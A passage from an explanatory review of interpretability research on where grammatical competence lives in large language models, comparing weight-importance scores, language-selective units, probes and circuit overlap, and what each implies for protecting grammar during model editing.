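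If both rules mostly pick out large weights, the natural baseline is the largest weights in each table, chosen without gradients or text. Zhang and colleagues compared their region with random and low-scoring weights, neither of which separates importance from size. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, argue that neither weights nor gradients alone are enough to identify important weights. Using a score that combines the two, they found small sets of weights, at most 0.5 per million, that badly degraded the models they tested when modified. That is at most about 3,500 weights in a model with seven billion.

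### Outlier dimensions

The highest-scoring weights in Llama 2 cluster in particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, and many of these belong to the same few coordinates of the residual stream. In the 13B model, which has 5,120 such coordinates, 2100 and 4743 stand out. Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights that write to a single coordinate with random values in every layer. Doing this for either of these two coordinates caused far more damage than doing it for any other they tried, including the next three in the ranking.

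Before each attention or feed-forward component, Llama 2 rescales the residual stream and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. Zhang and colleagues reset only the weight for coordinate 2100 in the first layer to 1, its value before training. Perplexity on Chinese text rose from 5.9 to 83,224. Resetting the weights for coordinates 2800 and 4200 did not change perplexity.

They also tried milder changes. Multiplying the weight by 10 gave a perplexity of 4,363, and multiplying it by 4 gave 258. After the fourfold change, the model continued the prompt "Fudan University is located in" with strings of syllables such as "tet" and "tat". Resetting the weight to 1 did more harm than multiplying it by 10, which suggests that training had set it well below 0.1. If so, the weight was scaling down the very large values in its coordinate, and increasing it let them overwhelm everything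 else. A weight with that role probably doesn't contain any grammar itself.

Coordinates like these are called outlier dimensions. Their values can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, according to work cited by Hanna and colleagues, and recording those values less precisely can be disastrous. Outlier dimensions also get high importance scores almost automatically, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies. Other things being equal, a coordinate 20 times larger gives the weights that multiply it gradients 20 times larger.

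So the region's effect might come entirely from a few outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the highest-scoring rows and columns from each table in the 13B model, with and without sparing the weights of the two outlier dimensions. Perplexity before removal was about 5.9.

| Dimensions removed | Attention and feed-forward, outliers included | Attention and feed-forward, outliers spared | Feed-forward only, outliers included | Feed-forward only, outliers spared |
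|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 | 155 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 | 33,996 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 | 32,573 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 465,740 (or 62,580) | 513,998 | 524,868 | 45.4 |

The paper gives two perplexities for removing ten dimensions with the outliers included. The main table has 465,740.125, as does an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, while the table for the outlier test has 62,579.516. The larger figure is probably right, because the smaller one looks like a miscopy of the 7B model's result, 62,759.516, which has the same digits with two swapped. At least one other result is inconsistent. German perplexity after a random 3% removal is 15.4 in one table, which would be better than the intact model's 18.4, but 21.4 in another table whose random results are otherwise identical. Neither discrepancy affects the argument, since a model with a perplexity of 62,580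 is as unusable as one with 465,740.

The results are mixed. When only one dimension is removed, the outliers account for nearly all of the collapse. In the feed-forward layers, they account for most of it even when ten dimensions are removed, and sparing them lowers perplexity from over half a million to 45. But when ten dimensions are removed from the attention and feed-forward layers together, the model collapses even if the outliers are spared, while removing ten random dimensions raises perplexity only to 7.0. In the 7B model, sparing the outliers doesn't help much once more than one dimension is removed. With three removed, perplexity was 57,308 when the outliers were spared and 72,594 when they weren't. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the region contains other weights that matter.

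Removing those other weights from attention and the feed-forward layers together also does more harm than the separate effects combined. With the outliers spared, removing ten dimensions from attention alone gave a perplexity of 121, and doing so from the feed-forward layers alone gave 45. If the two increases in loss simply added up, removing both would give a perplexity of roughly 900, but it gave 513,998. Attention and feed-forward layers may partly make up for each other's damage, or two moderate disturbances may together push the model into a state in which it stops working entirely.

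### The objection to setting weights to zero

Hanna and colleagues doubt that these experiments identify anything specific to language. The first of their two reasons is their general objection, described earlier, that zeroing can push a model into a state that never normally arises.

Zeroing 3% of the weights at random did little harm, but this control matches the region only in the number of weights. The score favours large weights, and zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one. If the region's weights were typically ten times the size of random ones, zeroing them would change each table ten times as much. A fair comparison would match the size of the change, either by zeroing more of the ordinary weights or by shrinking the region's weights only part of the way to zero.

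Perplexities far worse than guessing and the quick return of English are also consistent with the first objection. Damage doesn't require setting weights to zero, since multiplying one weight by 4 was enough to ruin the 13B model's output. That result doesn't support the claim about language, however, because a fourfold change to an outlier dimension also takes the model well outside its normal range.

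The second objection is that nobody checked whether removing the region harms language selectively. Hanna and colleagues point out that the weights might be crucial to all of the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity in 30 languages, which shows that the damage extends beyond one language but not whether it also affects other abilities. An equally severe loss of arithmetic would be hard to detect, because a language model answers in text, and one that produces only stray syllables fails every test. To test for selective harm, the removal would have to be mild enough to leave a working model. An experimenter could delete the region gradually until perplexity had, for example, doubled, and then check whether scores on minimal pairs had fallen further than scores on arithmetic or factual recall.

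This objection matters less than the first to someone who only wants to edit a model safely, because weights that everything depends on are worth protecting, whatever they are for. But protecting them may prevent only outright collapse. A model whose outlier dimensions are intact can still lose a rare construction or the meaning of a word.

### Regions for single languages

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of selectivity between languages. For each of the six training languages, they took the top 1% of weights in the 7B model and discarded any that also appeared among the top or bottom 1% for the other five. What remained was a region specific to one language, largely free of the weights that every language needs. Zeroing such a region did serious but limited damage:

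| Region removed | Perplexity in that language | Other languages clearly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 → 135.0 | Persian, 6.5 → 43.4 |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian, 14.9 → 27.0; Portuguese, 15.3 → 26.9 |
| Russian | 12.1 → 41.4 | Ukrainian, 9.4 → 22.6 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | none |
| Korean | 5.0 → 13.1 | Japanese, 10.9 → 15.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 → 12.1 | none, or perhaps Japanese, 10.9 → 12.9 |

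In the rest of the eleven languages tested, perplexity never rose by as much as 20%. Removing the Chinese region raised perplexity on Japanese by 18%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the two languages. But removing the Arabic region raised perplexity on Ukrainian by 19%, so the Japanese increase may be background damage rather than an effect of similarity.

These figures partly answer the first objection. The method still zeroes high-scoring weights, yet the model keeps working in most languages. Damage that falls mainly on Arabic and Persian is hard to explain as a general malfunction.

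It is less clear what the regions contain. The earlier version of the paper called them regions for language families and explained the link between Russian and Ukrainian by noting that both are Slavic. But Persian belongs to the same family as Russian and Spanish, not Arabic, and shares mainly an alphabet and many borrowed words with Arabic. The later version attributes the overlaps to similar letters or sentence structure. Shared letters would explain the overlap between Persian and Arabic, and sentence structure may explain the one between Korean and Japanese, which use different scripts but have similar word order. Some of these weights may therefore deal with the tokens of a particular script and have little to do with grammar.

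One multiple-choice test provides only weak evidence that removing a language's region destroys knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used ArabicMMLU, an Arabic version of the knowledge test MMLU, and kept only the questions whose correct answer was not A. Accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5% when they removed the Arabic region, and was 26.7% when they removed the Vietnamese one. But the questions had up to five options, and guessing among four or five would score 20% to 25%, so the intact model had shown little knowledge to lose. Without the Arabic region, the model mostly started answering A, and the average probability of that option rose from 0.36 to 0.64. On the English MMLU, removing either region lowered accuracy by about three points from 42.5%.

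One free-text example used the prompt "There are 365 days in a year and 12" in English, Arabic and Chinese. The model without its Arabic region still completed the English and Chinese versions sensibly, but it repeated nonsense in Arabic. The model could evidently still use the fact about months when prompted in English or Chinese.

### The 2026 replication

All of these results come from two sizes of one model released in 2023. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, repeated the main removal on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights: the same two Llama 2 models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from the Mistral family. They trained each model separately on English, Chinese and French novels, including *Jane Eyre*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Les Misérables*. They scored each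 weight's importance by multiplying its absolute value by the sum of its absolute gradients over all training steps, so gradients from different steps could not cancel. They then added the scores for the three languages and zeroed the top 1% of weights in each component of each layer.

The model collapsed again, with the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on English Wikipedia text rising from 6.75 to 3,792,673. In the intact model, the internal representations of words in the three languages formed separate clusters, but these merged after the removal. Cui and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from the damaged model's activity. Accuracy fell in all three languages for the depth of the sentence's syntactic tree, its main constituents and whether two coordinated clauses had been swapped. It also fell for sentence length, which is not a grammatical property.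 It fell most for the main constituents and the swapped clauses, which is weak evidence that the damage affects structure more.

They were mainly interested in the brain, and used scans of 112 people listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They predicted the activity at each point in a listener's brain from a language model's activity on the same text, then checked the predictions against held-out recordings. Removing the model's core region reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60% on average, more than removing random weights did. The correlation fell most in temporal and frontal areas that respond to language.

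Cui and colleagues also found single-language regions by looking for weights that ranked much higher for one language than for the other two. Zeroing these weights left the three clusters separate. In the Mistral model they describe in detail, it also weakened predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of the matching language. Zeroing the English weights affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and zeroing the French weights affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

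The replication makes it unlikely that the core region is a quirk of Llama 2, but it is much weaker evidence that the region is specific to language. The method is close to the original, so it also tends to select large weights, and Cui and colleagues had no condition that spared outlier dimensions. The brain results don't settle the question either, because a model whose internal activity has turned to noise will predict very little brain activity. The losses will be largest where the intact model predicted best, which in these experiments was in the language areas.

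Cui and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the fall in brain prediction could partly reflect general corruption of the model, and that random removals reduce this worry but don't eliminate it. They propose removing different percentages of the region to see how the damage grows, and comparing its removal with other removals that raise perplexity by the same amount.

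## Locating units that respond to language

Scoring weights requires computing gradients and, in Zhang and colleagues' case, further training. Another approach, which takes less compute, is to record a model's activity and look for units that respond more strongly to language than to something else. It needs only a few hundred short texts and no training.

The idea of locating language units in a model comes from the search for the human language network. Mahowald and colleagues suggest defining formal competence as the computations that take place in that network in humans. If a model has a counterpart to the network, researchers might find it with the comparison that neuroscientists use, and someone editing the model could then protect it.

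### Sentences and non-words

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran language models on test materials that neuroscientists use with human volunteers. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Give the model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, cutting each to at most twelve tokens so that the two kinds have similar lengths.
2. Record every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer, at the last token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, which makes 131,072 units.
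3. Ignore the sign of each value and use a t-test to compare each unit's values on sentences with its values on non-words.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t, which is about 1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B.
5. Disable them and test the model. Then do the same with equally many units drawn at random from the rest, and average over three draws.

The test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

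where m₁ is the unit's average on sentences, s₁ is the standard deviation and n₁ is the number of sentences, with m₂, s₂ and n₂ the same for non-words. A unit that averages 3.0 on sentences and 2.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, has a t of about 5.5.

AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units in ten models with up to 13 billion weights. They used BLiMP, GLUE and SyntaxGym, a set of 30 tests of syntax. These are the average scores across the ten models:

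| Test | Intact model (%) | 1% language units disabled (%) | 1% random units disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, so the models lost nearly three quarters of their advantage over chance. Their output also became incoherent. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact Mistral 7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and so did the version with random units disabled. With its language units disabled, the model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

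The effect varied widely between models. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of units, but disabling the top 0.125% (about 164 units) lowered the BLiMP score from 86% to 67% in Llama 2 and only from 82% to 80% in Llama 3.1. Disabling random units wasn't always harmless either. In Gemma 2B, disabling a random 1% lowered the score from 81% to 72%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the units were less active on arithmetic, computer code and random characters than on sentences, as the human language network is. But this doesn't show that the units matter only for language. The researchers concede that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it fails at any task posed in words. Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, said that the rest of the model could probably still work well but that they hadn't tested this. He was quoted in a news article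 for EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works (Peterse, 2025). The evidence on the core linguistic region also lacks this test.

A sensible contrast can also fail to find units that matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found signs of specialized reasoning units in three of ten models and of social units in four. In Phi-3.5 Mini, disabling the reasoning units lowered the score on a multiple-choice mathematics test from 40% to 32%, while disabling random units did no harm. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, disabling the reasoning units did no harm. An editor would therefore have to test the effect of disabling the units in the model being edited before relying on them.

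### Units with large values

Comparing average activity alone is likely to select units with very large values, such as those in outlier dimensions, whatever they do. The t-test removes the simplest form of this bias by dividing the difference between the averages by a measure of their spread, so multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves its t unchanged.

However, ignoring the sign brings back part of the bias. Suppose unit A averages 0.5 on sentences and −0.5 on non-words, unit B averages 20.5 and 19.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Both units distinguish sentences from non-words equally well. But without the signs, A's values are the same size on both kinds of text and its t is zero, while B's t is about 11. The procedure therefore favours units whose values stay far from zero.

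The ablation then magnifies the effect, as it does with large weights, because setting B to zero removes a value of about 20, while setting A to zero removes only about 0.5. A fair control would disable units whose values are just as large but that respond equally to sentences and non-words.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (2025) tests the reasoning and social contrasts on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights. It compares the selected units with random units and with units that are barely active during the task. The comparison with barely active units shows whether high activity matters at all, but it cannot separate the effect of a unit's activity from the effect of its selectivity. Until someone compares language units with equally active units that don't respond selectively to language, a set of language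 units might consist largely of units the model needs for all its computation, and much of the model's grammar might lie outside the set.

### Correct and incorrect sentences

Sentences and non-word strings differ in almost every way, including syntax, meaning, spelling and how familiar the tokens are. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower contrast. It compared activity on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP's minimal pairs, separately for each of the 67 constructions, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. For each construction, it again kept the top 1% of units.

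The selection was consistent. When they split the 1,000 pairs for a construction in half and searched each half separately, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the construction, compared with about 1% for two random sets.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether units with unusually large or variable values could explain this. They took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the search. If such units came up regardless of the contrast, the two halves would still have shared many units, but the overlap was 1.03%, about chance level. This only partly rules out an effect of large values, because the randomly labelled groups did not differ in grammaticality. The test therefore cannot show whether the procedure favours units with large values when there is a real difference.

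To see whether the units matter, they disabled the set found on one half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Units disabled | Replacement value | Accuracy lost, selected units (points) | Accuracy lost, random units (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% | mean | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 5% | zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |

Disabling a random 5% of units did nearly as much harm as disabling the selected 5%. Enlarging the selected set therefore adds many units that matter no more to the construction than any others.

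The row for mean replacement is hard to interpret, although it appears to count strongly against the method. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced every disabled unit with the average over all units in all layers, rather than that unit's own average. In five of the seven models this average was almost exactly zero, so the test was nearly the same as before. The extra damage from random units probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 4B. Replacing each unit with its own average would be more informative.

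The damage also varied between models. Gemma 3 4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.7, but the other five lost 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek 7B lost only 0.8. The constructions with the most consistent sets were not the most damaged when those sets were disabled, so finding the same units repeatedly doesn't show that they are worth protecting.

### How far kinds of agreement share units

Words agree when their forms match, as in "these books" (determiner and noun), "the dogs bark" (subject and verb) and "the girl saw herself" (pronoun and the noun it refers to). BLiMP has several constructions for each kind of agreement. On average, constructions that test determiner–noun agreement shared 69% of their units, compared with 40% for subject–verb agreement and 23% for pronoun agreement.

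Different kinds of agreement shared fewer units, between 15% and 23%, but more than the 6% to 8% that agreement shared with other constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. The numbers support this, though some of the overlap may come from units that respond to odd sentences in general. As a check, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals shared 13% with the agreement units, only slightly less than the 15% minimum between two kinds of agreement.

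For protection, the low figures matter more than the high ones. A set found with subject–verb agreement would contain less than a quarter of the units for other kinds of agreement and less than a tenth of those for most other grammar. The editor could find and protect the units for every construction, but 67 sets of 1% each would cover 67% of the model's units if none overlapped. The real total would be smaller, but it might still be large enough to interfere with the edit.

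The units for subject–verb agreement can also differ between languages. In Gemma, those for Russian and English overlapped by 10% on average and those for Chinese and English by 2%, so protecting only the units located in English would leave Chinese agreement almost entirely unprotected. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more of these units.

The context of a sentence may also matter. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models with English as the second language and one of 15 other languages as the first. Grammar neurons for English were most active in the middle layers when the model read an English sentence alone. When the sentence followed its own translation into the first language, the activity moved to the last layers. A search that uses isolated sentences, such as those in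 BLiMP, could miss the units that handle grammar in running text.

### Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help Llama 3 8B predict a word of the right grammatical category. They searched the 458,752 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, using gradients instead of an activity contrast.

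They gave the model unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. To make sure that the context really determined the category, they had another model complete each sentence ten times, and kept only sentences where the next word was always of the same category as in the original. For each sentence they scored every neuron by integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's value f from zero to its normal level in small steps, averages the gradient of the category's probability P over the steps, and multiplies the average by f:

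score = f × average of dP/df between 0 and f

Zhang and colleagues' score for weights relies on the gradient at a single point, a weakness that integrated gradients avoid. With enough steps, a neuron's integrated-gradients score equals the change in probability when the neuron goes from zero to its normal value.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each sentence, then the 100 that came up most often for each category. They used a chi-squared test to remove the roughly one-fifth that contributed about equally to all four categories. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the category of the predicted word in 41.2% of new test cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

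| Category originally predicted | Changed, selected neurons disabled | Changed, random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The gap is much wider than in the agreement experiment, but the method makes a wide gap likely. It selects neurons that would change the prediction if set to zero, and the test then sets them to zero and checks for that change. The new result is that the same neurons matter in sentences that were not used to find them. The test doesn't show that they specialize in grammar, since a model that output noise would also predict words of the wrong category. A better control would disable neurons that contribute just as much to the prediction but do so equally for all four categories, such as those the chi-squared test removed.

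Feed-forward neurons are easier to protect in practice than coordinates of the residual stream. Each neuron has its own incoming weights, which an editor can freeze, whereas holding a residual-stream coordinate steady means controlling what every earlier component writes to it. Freezing the direct weights is not a complete safeguard in either case, because an edit in an earlier layer can still change the input those weights receive.

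### Dependence on the importance measure

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They used matched Chinese and English sentences to find neurons specific to each language, then disabled each set and checked whether the loss on new sentences rose more in that language than in the other.

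They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which is the neuron version of the weight score. For nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how much more active each neuron was in one language than in the other, which is closer to AlKhamissi and colleagues' method.

| Language | Selective damage, activation times gradient | Selective damage, difference in activity |
|---|---|---|
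| Chinese | 17 of 17 models | 7 of 9 models |
| English | 5 of 17 models | 7 of 9 models |

Gradient-based methods can localize Chinese everywhere but mostly cannot localize English, while activity-based methods localize both equally easily. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry flips when activity is used instead of gradients, but by these counts it disappears. Their explanation is that a neuron can be very active on Chinese text without the model's predictions depending on it.

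The experiment was small, with 32 sentences per language for the search and 12 for the test, and it disabled neurons by setting them to zero. Under the gradient ranking, taking both languages together, disabling a language's neurons hurt that language more than the other in all 17 models, so some language-specific structure does exist. But an editor who used only one measure could conclude that English has no neurons worth protecting, when the other measure would have found some. Gradients are the better guide to what an edit might break because they take the model's output into account. Units that only the activity measure selects need to be tested by ablation before an editor decides whether to protect them.

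### Reading grammaticality from a few neurons

A third way to search is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activity. Wang and colleagues trained one to detect grammaticality. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained the probe to distinguish the two versions using the model's activity at the last token. The probe also worked on languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored a randomly chosen correct Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when sentences were scored by their probability.

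To test how few neurons the probe needed, the researchers added a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, until about ten neurons were left, or 0.01% of the total. A probe trained on those ten still judged grammaticality well. Probes trained on random sets of the same size also worked, but less accurately, and the gap widened as the sets shrank. The chosen neurons therefore carry more of the signal than most, but protecting only those ten may leave out others that also carry it.

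A probe can succeed with a random set of units because the signal may be spread across the whole layer. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, and a grammatical sentence raises each by 0.1 while an ungrammatical one lowers each by 0.1, on top of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single unit barely distinguishes the two. The average of any 100 units has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 84% of the time. The average of all 4,096 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, so its sign is almost never wrong. If an experimenter disables the 100 units that the probe used, the average of the remaining 3,996 is still 6.3 standard deviations from zero, so the model loses almost none of the information.

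The model may also not use the signal where the probe finds it. A passenger can judge a car's speed from the noise of the engine, but muffling the engine doesn't slow the car down. Similarly, later layers might not use the activity that the probe reads, because it is a by-product of some other computation. Wu and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to make models write about particular concepts, such as Paris. Fixing the value of the neuron most selective for a concept only made the text worse, while adding a pattern of activity across many units brought the concept into the text.

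The neurons a probe picks out are therefore poor candidates for a protected set unless disabling them also does damage. Even then, if the signal is spread as widely as the random sets suggest, freezing ten neurons would not stop an edit from changing the signal in all the others. The editor would have to protect a direction, meaning the pattern across units.

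## Locating circuits, and whether grammar has one shared region

Disabling a set of weights or units can show that a model needs them for a task, but not that they are all it needs. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between the two in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which studied attention heads, the parallel parts that make up each attention layer. They disabled random groups of heads in Llama and Qwen models, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to identify which heads caused the losses. Disabling as few as five heads cut performance on a task such as mathematics by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. But when they kept the selected heads and disabled most of the others, the model did the task badly. Protecting only those five heads during editing would therefore leave much of what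 mathematics depends on open to damage.

A circuit is a small part of the model, usually no more than 5%, that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. Removing it ruins the model's performance on the task, while disabling everything else leaves the model able to do the task.

### Finding a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers first treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. Each component reads the sum of what all earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so it is connected to all of them. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its graph has more than half a million connections. The search then takes four steps.

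1. Pair each input with an altered version that calls for a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Choose a score for the task, here the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones.
2. Estimate how much the score would change if a connection carried its value from the altered input. Testing the connections individually would take a separate run for each, so a method called edge attribution patching estimates them all together. For a connection from one component to another, the estimate is (z′ − z) · g, where z is the sender's output on the original input, z′ is its output on the altered one, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the receiver's input.
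3. Rank the connections by the size of the estimate. The ranking ignores the sign, so connections that work against the right answer also count.
4. Run the model on the original input, but let every connection outside the top n carry its value from the altered input. The circuit is the smallest set that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance.

The estimate in step 2 is often inaccurate because, like the importance score for weights, it relies on the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by using gradients at several steps from the altered input to the original.

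The quantity that has to reach 85% is called faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the intact model's score on the original input, m₀ is its score on the altered input, and m_C is the score when only the circuit receives the original values. Suppose the intact model scores 0.5 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.5 on "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit alone scores 0.36, its faithfulness is 0.86, which meets the threshold. A threshold of 100% would add many connections that each contribute very little.

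A circuit is sufficient only in a limited sense, because the rest of the model keeps running on a nearly identical sentence. Both versions of the cabinet sentence need a verb, so the parts that make the model expect one have much the same values in both runs and need not appear in the circuit. The circuit contains the parts that carry the difference between "key" and "keys". Bair and colleagues' test was much harsher, because they set the output of the other heads to zero.

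### How much grammar circuits overlap

Hanna and colleagues used this method to check whether language models have anything like the brain's language network. They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion weights on ten tasks, using 500 examples per task. The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, word categories ("Roses are a type of flower") and the plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults"). The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, remembering which object is in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

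If the models had a single language region, formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with functional ones. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal task and a functional one.

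If two circuits of 100 connections share 26, their overlap is 26/174, or 0.15. Protecting one formal circuit would therefore cover only about a quarter of another of the same size. An overlap of 0.15 is far too small to be a shared region, though it is far above the roughly 0.005 expected by chance for two random circuits that each contain 1% of the connections.

Differences in circuit size make the overlap look smaller than it is. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects contained 3%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each circuit lay inside each of the others. Most other circuits contained much of the small circuits for agreement and pronoun gender, but not of those for word categories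 or negative contexts. Protecting a large circuit would cover more of the other circuits than protecting a small one, but would leave less of the model free for the edit.

The functional tasks were also posed in English, which might explain why their circuits overlapped with the formal ones at all. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added one task with bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and another that required repeating a random token. The circuits for these two tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average.

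The circuits overlapped mostly in the feed-forward layers, all of which were used by every circuit. When the researchers excluded this shared backbone, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. If the backbone consisted of exactly the same connections in every circuit, the overlap would have started at 0.33 or higher, because the circuits would have had at least half their connections in common. The exclusion probably also removed connections between feed-forward layers that only some circuits use.

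ROME and its successors write facts into feed-forward layers, so an editor cannot avoid the grammar circuits by picking a different layer. However, a layer counts as part of a circuit if even one of its connections does, so grammar may not need everything in the layer.

### Whether one circuit can do another's task

Overlap counts all connections equally, although some matter much more than others. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is the share of performance on one task that another task's circuit recovers. By this measure, formal and functional tasks do separate:

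| Circuit and task | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group, whereas grouping by circuit overlap had mixed formal and functional tasks. The two kinds of task separated more clearly when the researchers built circuits from whole components, or from single coordinates of each component's output, instead of from connections.

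The two measures can disagree if a few shared connections account for much of the performance. Those connections would be the obvious ones to protect first. But a median of 0.11 means that a formal circuit typically recovers only a ninth of the performance on another formal task. An edit would normally cause a smaller loss, because the test replaces the value of every connection outside the circuit and an edit usually changes much less. Still, protecting the circuit for agreement gives no assurance that the rest of grammar is protected.

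### The case for a language module

A larger study reached a more confident conclusion. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue that language models develop modules resembling those of the human brain. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by multiplying the difference in its activation between the original and altered inputs by the gradient at a single point. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons (between 1,311 and 2,523).

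The neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Language was the most clearly separated domain, with 9.9% overlap between language tasks and 1.0% between language and other tasks. Similar wording doesn't fully explain the pattern. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best.

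The researchers then disabled the neurons chosen for one task and tested the model on another. In their main test, they replaced each chosen neuron's activation with its value on an altered version of the second task. Disabling neurons chosen for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point.

That contrast is partly built into the test. If the second task is "86 + 15", the replacement values come from a problem such as "86 + 16". The grammar of the two is identical, so neurons that handle grammar should have nearly the same values in both, and replacing them changes almost nothing. The test shows that these neurons don't carry the difference between 15 and 16, but not that the model can do arithmetic without them. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with replacements that don't have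 this weakness:

| Replacement for neurons chosen on a language task | Accuracy lost, other language tasks (points) | Accuracy lost, reasoning tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Value on an altered problem | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Average value | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 |

The selective effect remains, though it is smaller. The experiments on the core linguistic region lacked this check on selectivity, which provides the best evidence so far that some neurons matter for grammar and very little for reasoning. In a single written answer about a rubber band left in a hot car, zeroing a larger set of language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the neurons for physical reasoning made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact.

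### How far the two studies disagree

Han and colleagues' finding that language is separate from reasoning doesn't show that language is unified. An overlap of 9.9% means that two sets of 1,000 neurons share 180, so protecting the neurons for one language task would cover 18% of those for another. That is less than the quarter in Hanna and colleagues' circuits. The two studies differ more about separation, and much of that difference comes from how many neurons or connections they kept. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets, and the last column below gives the overlap that random sets of the same size would have.

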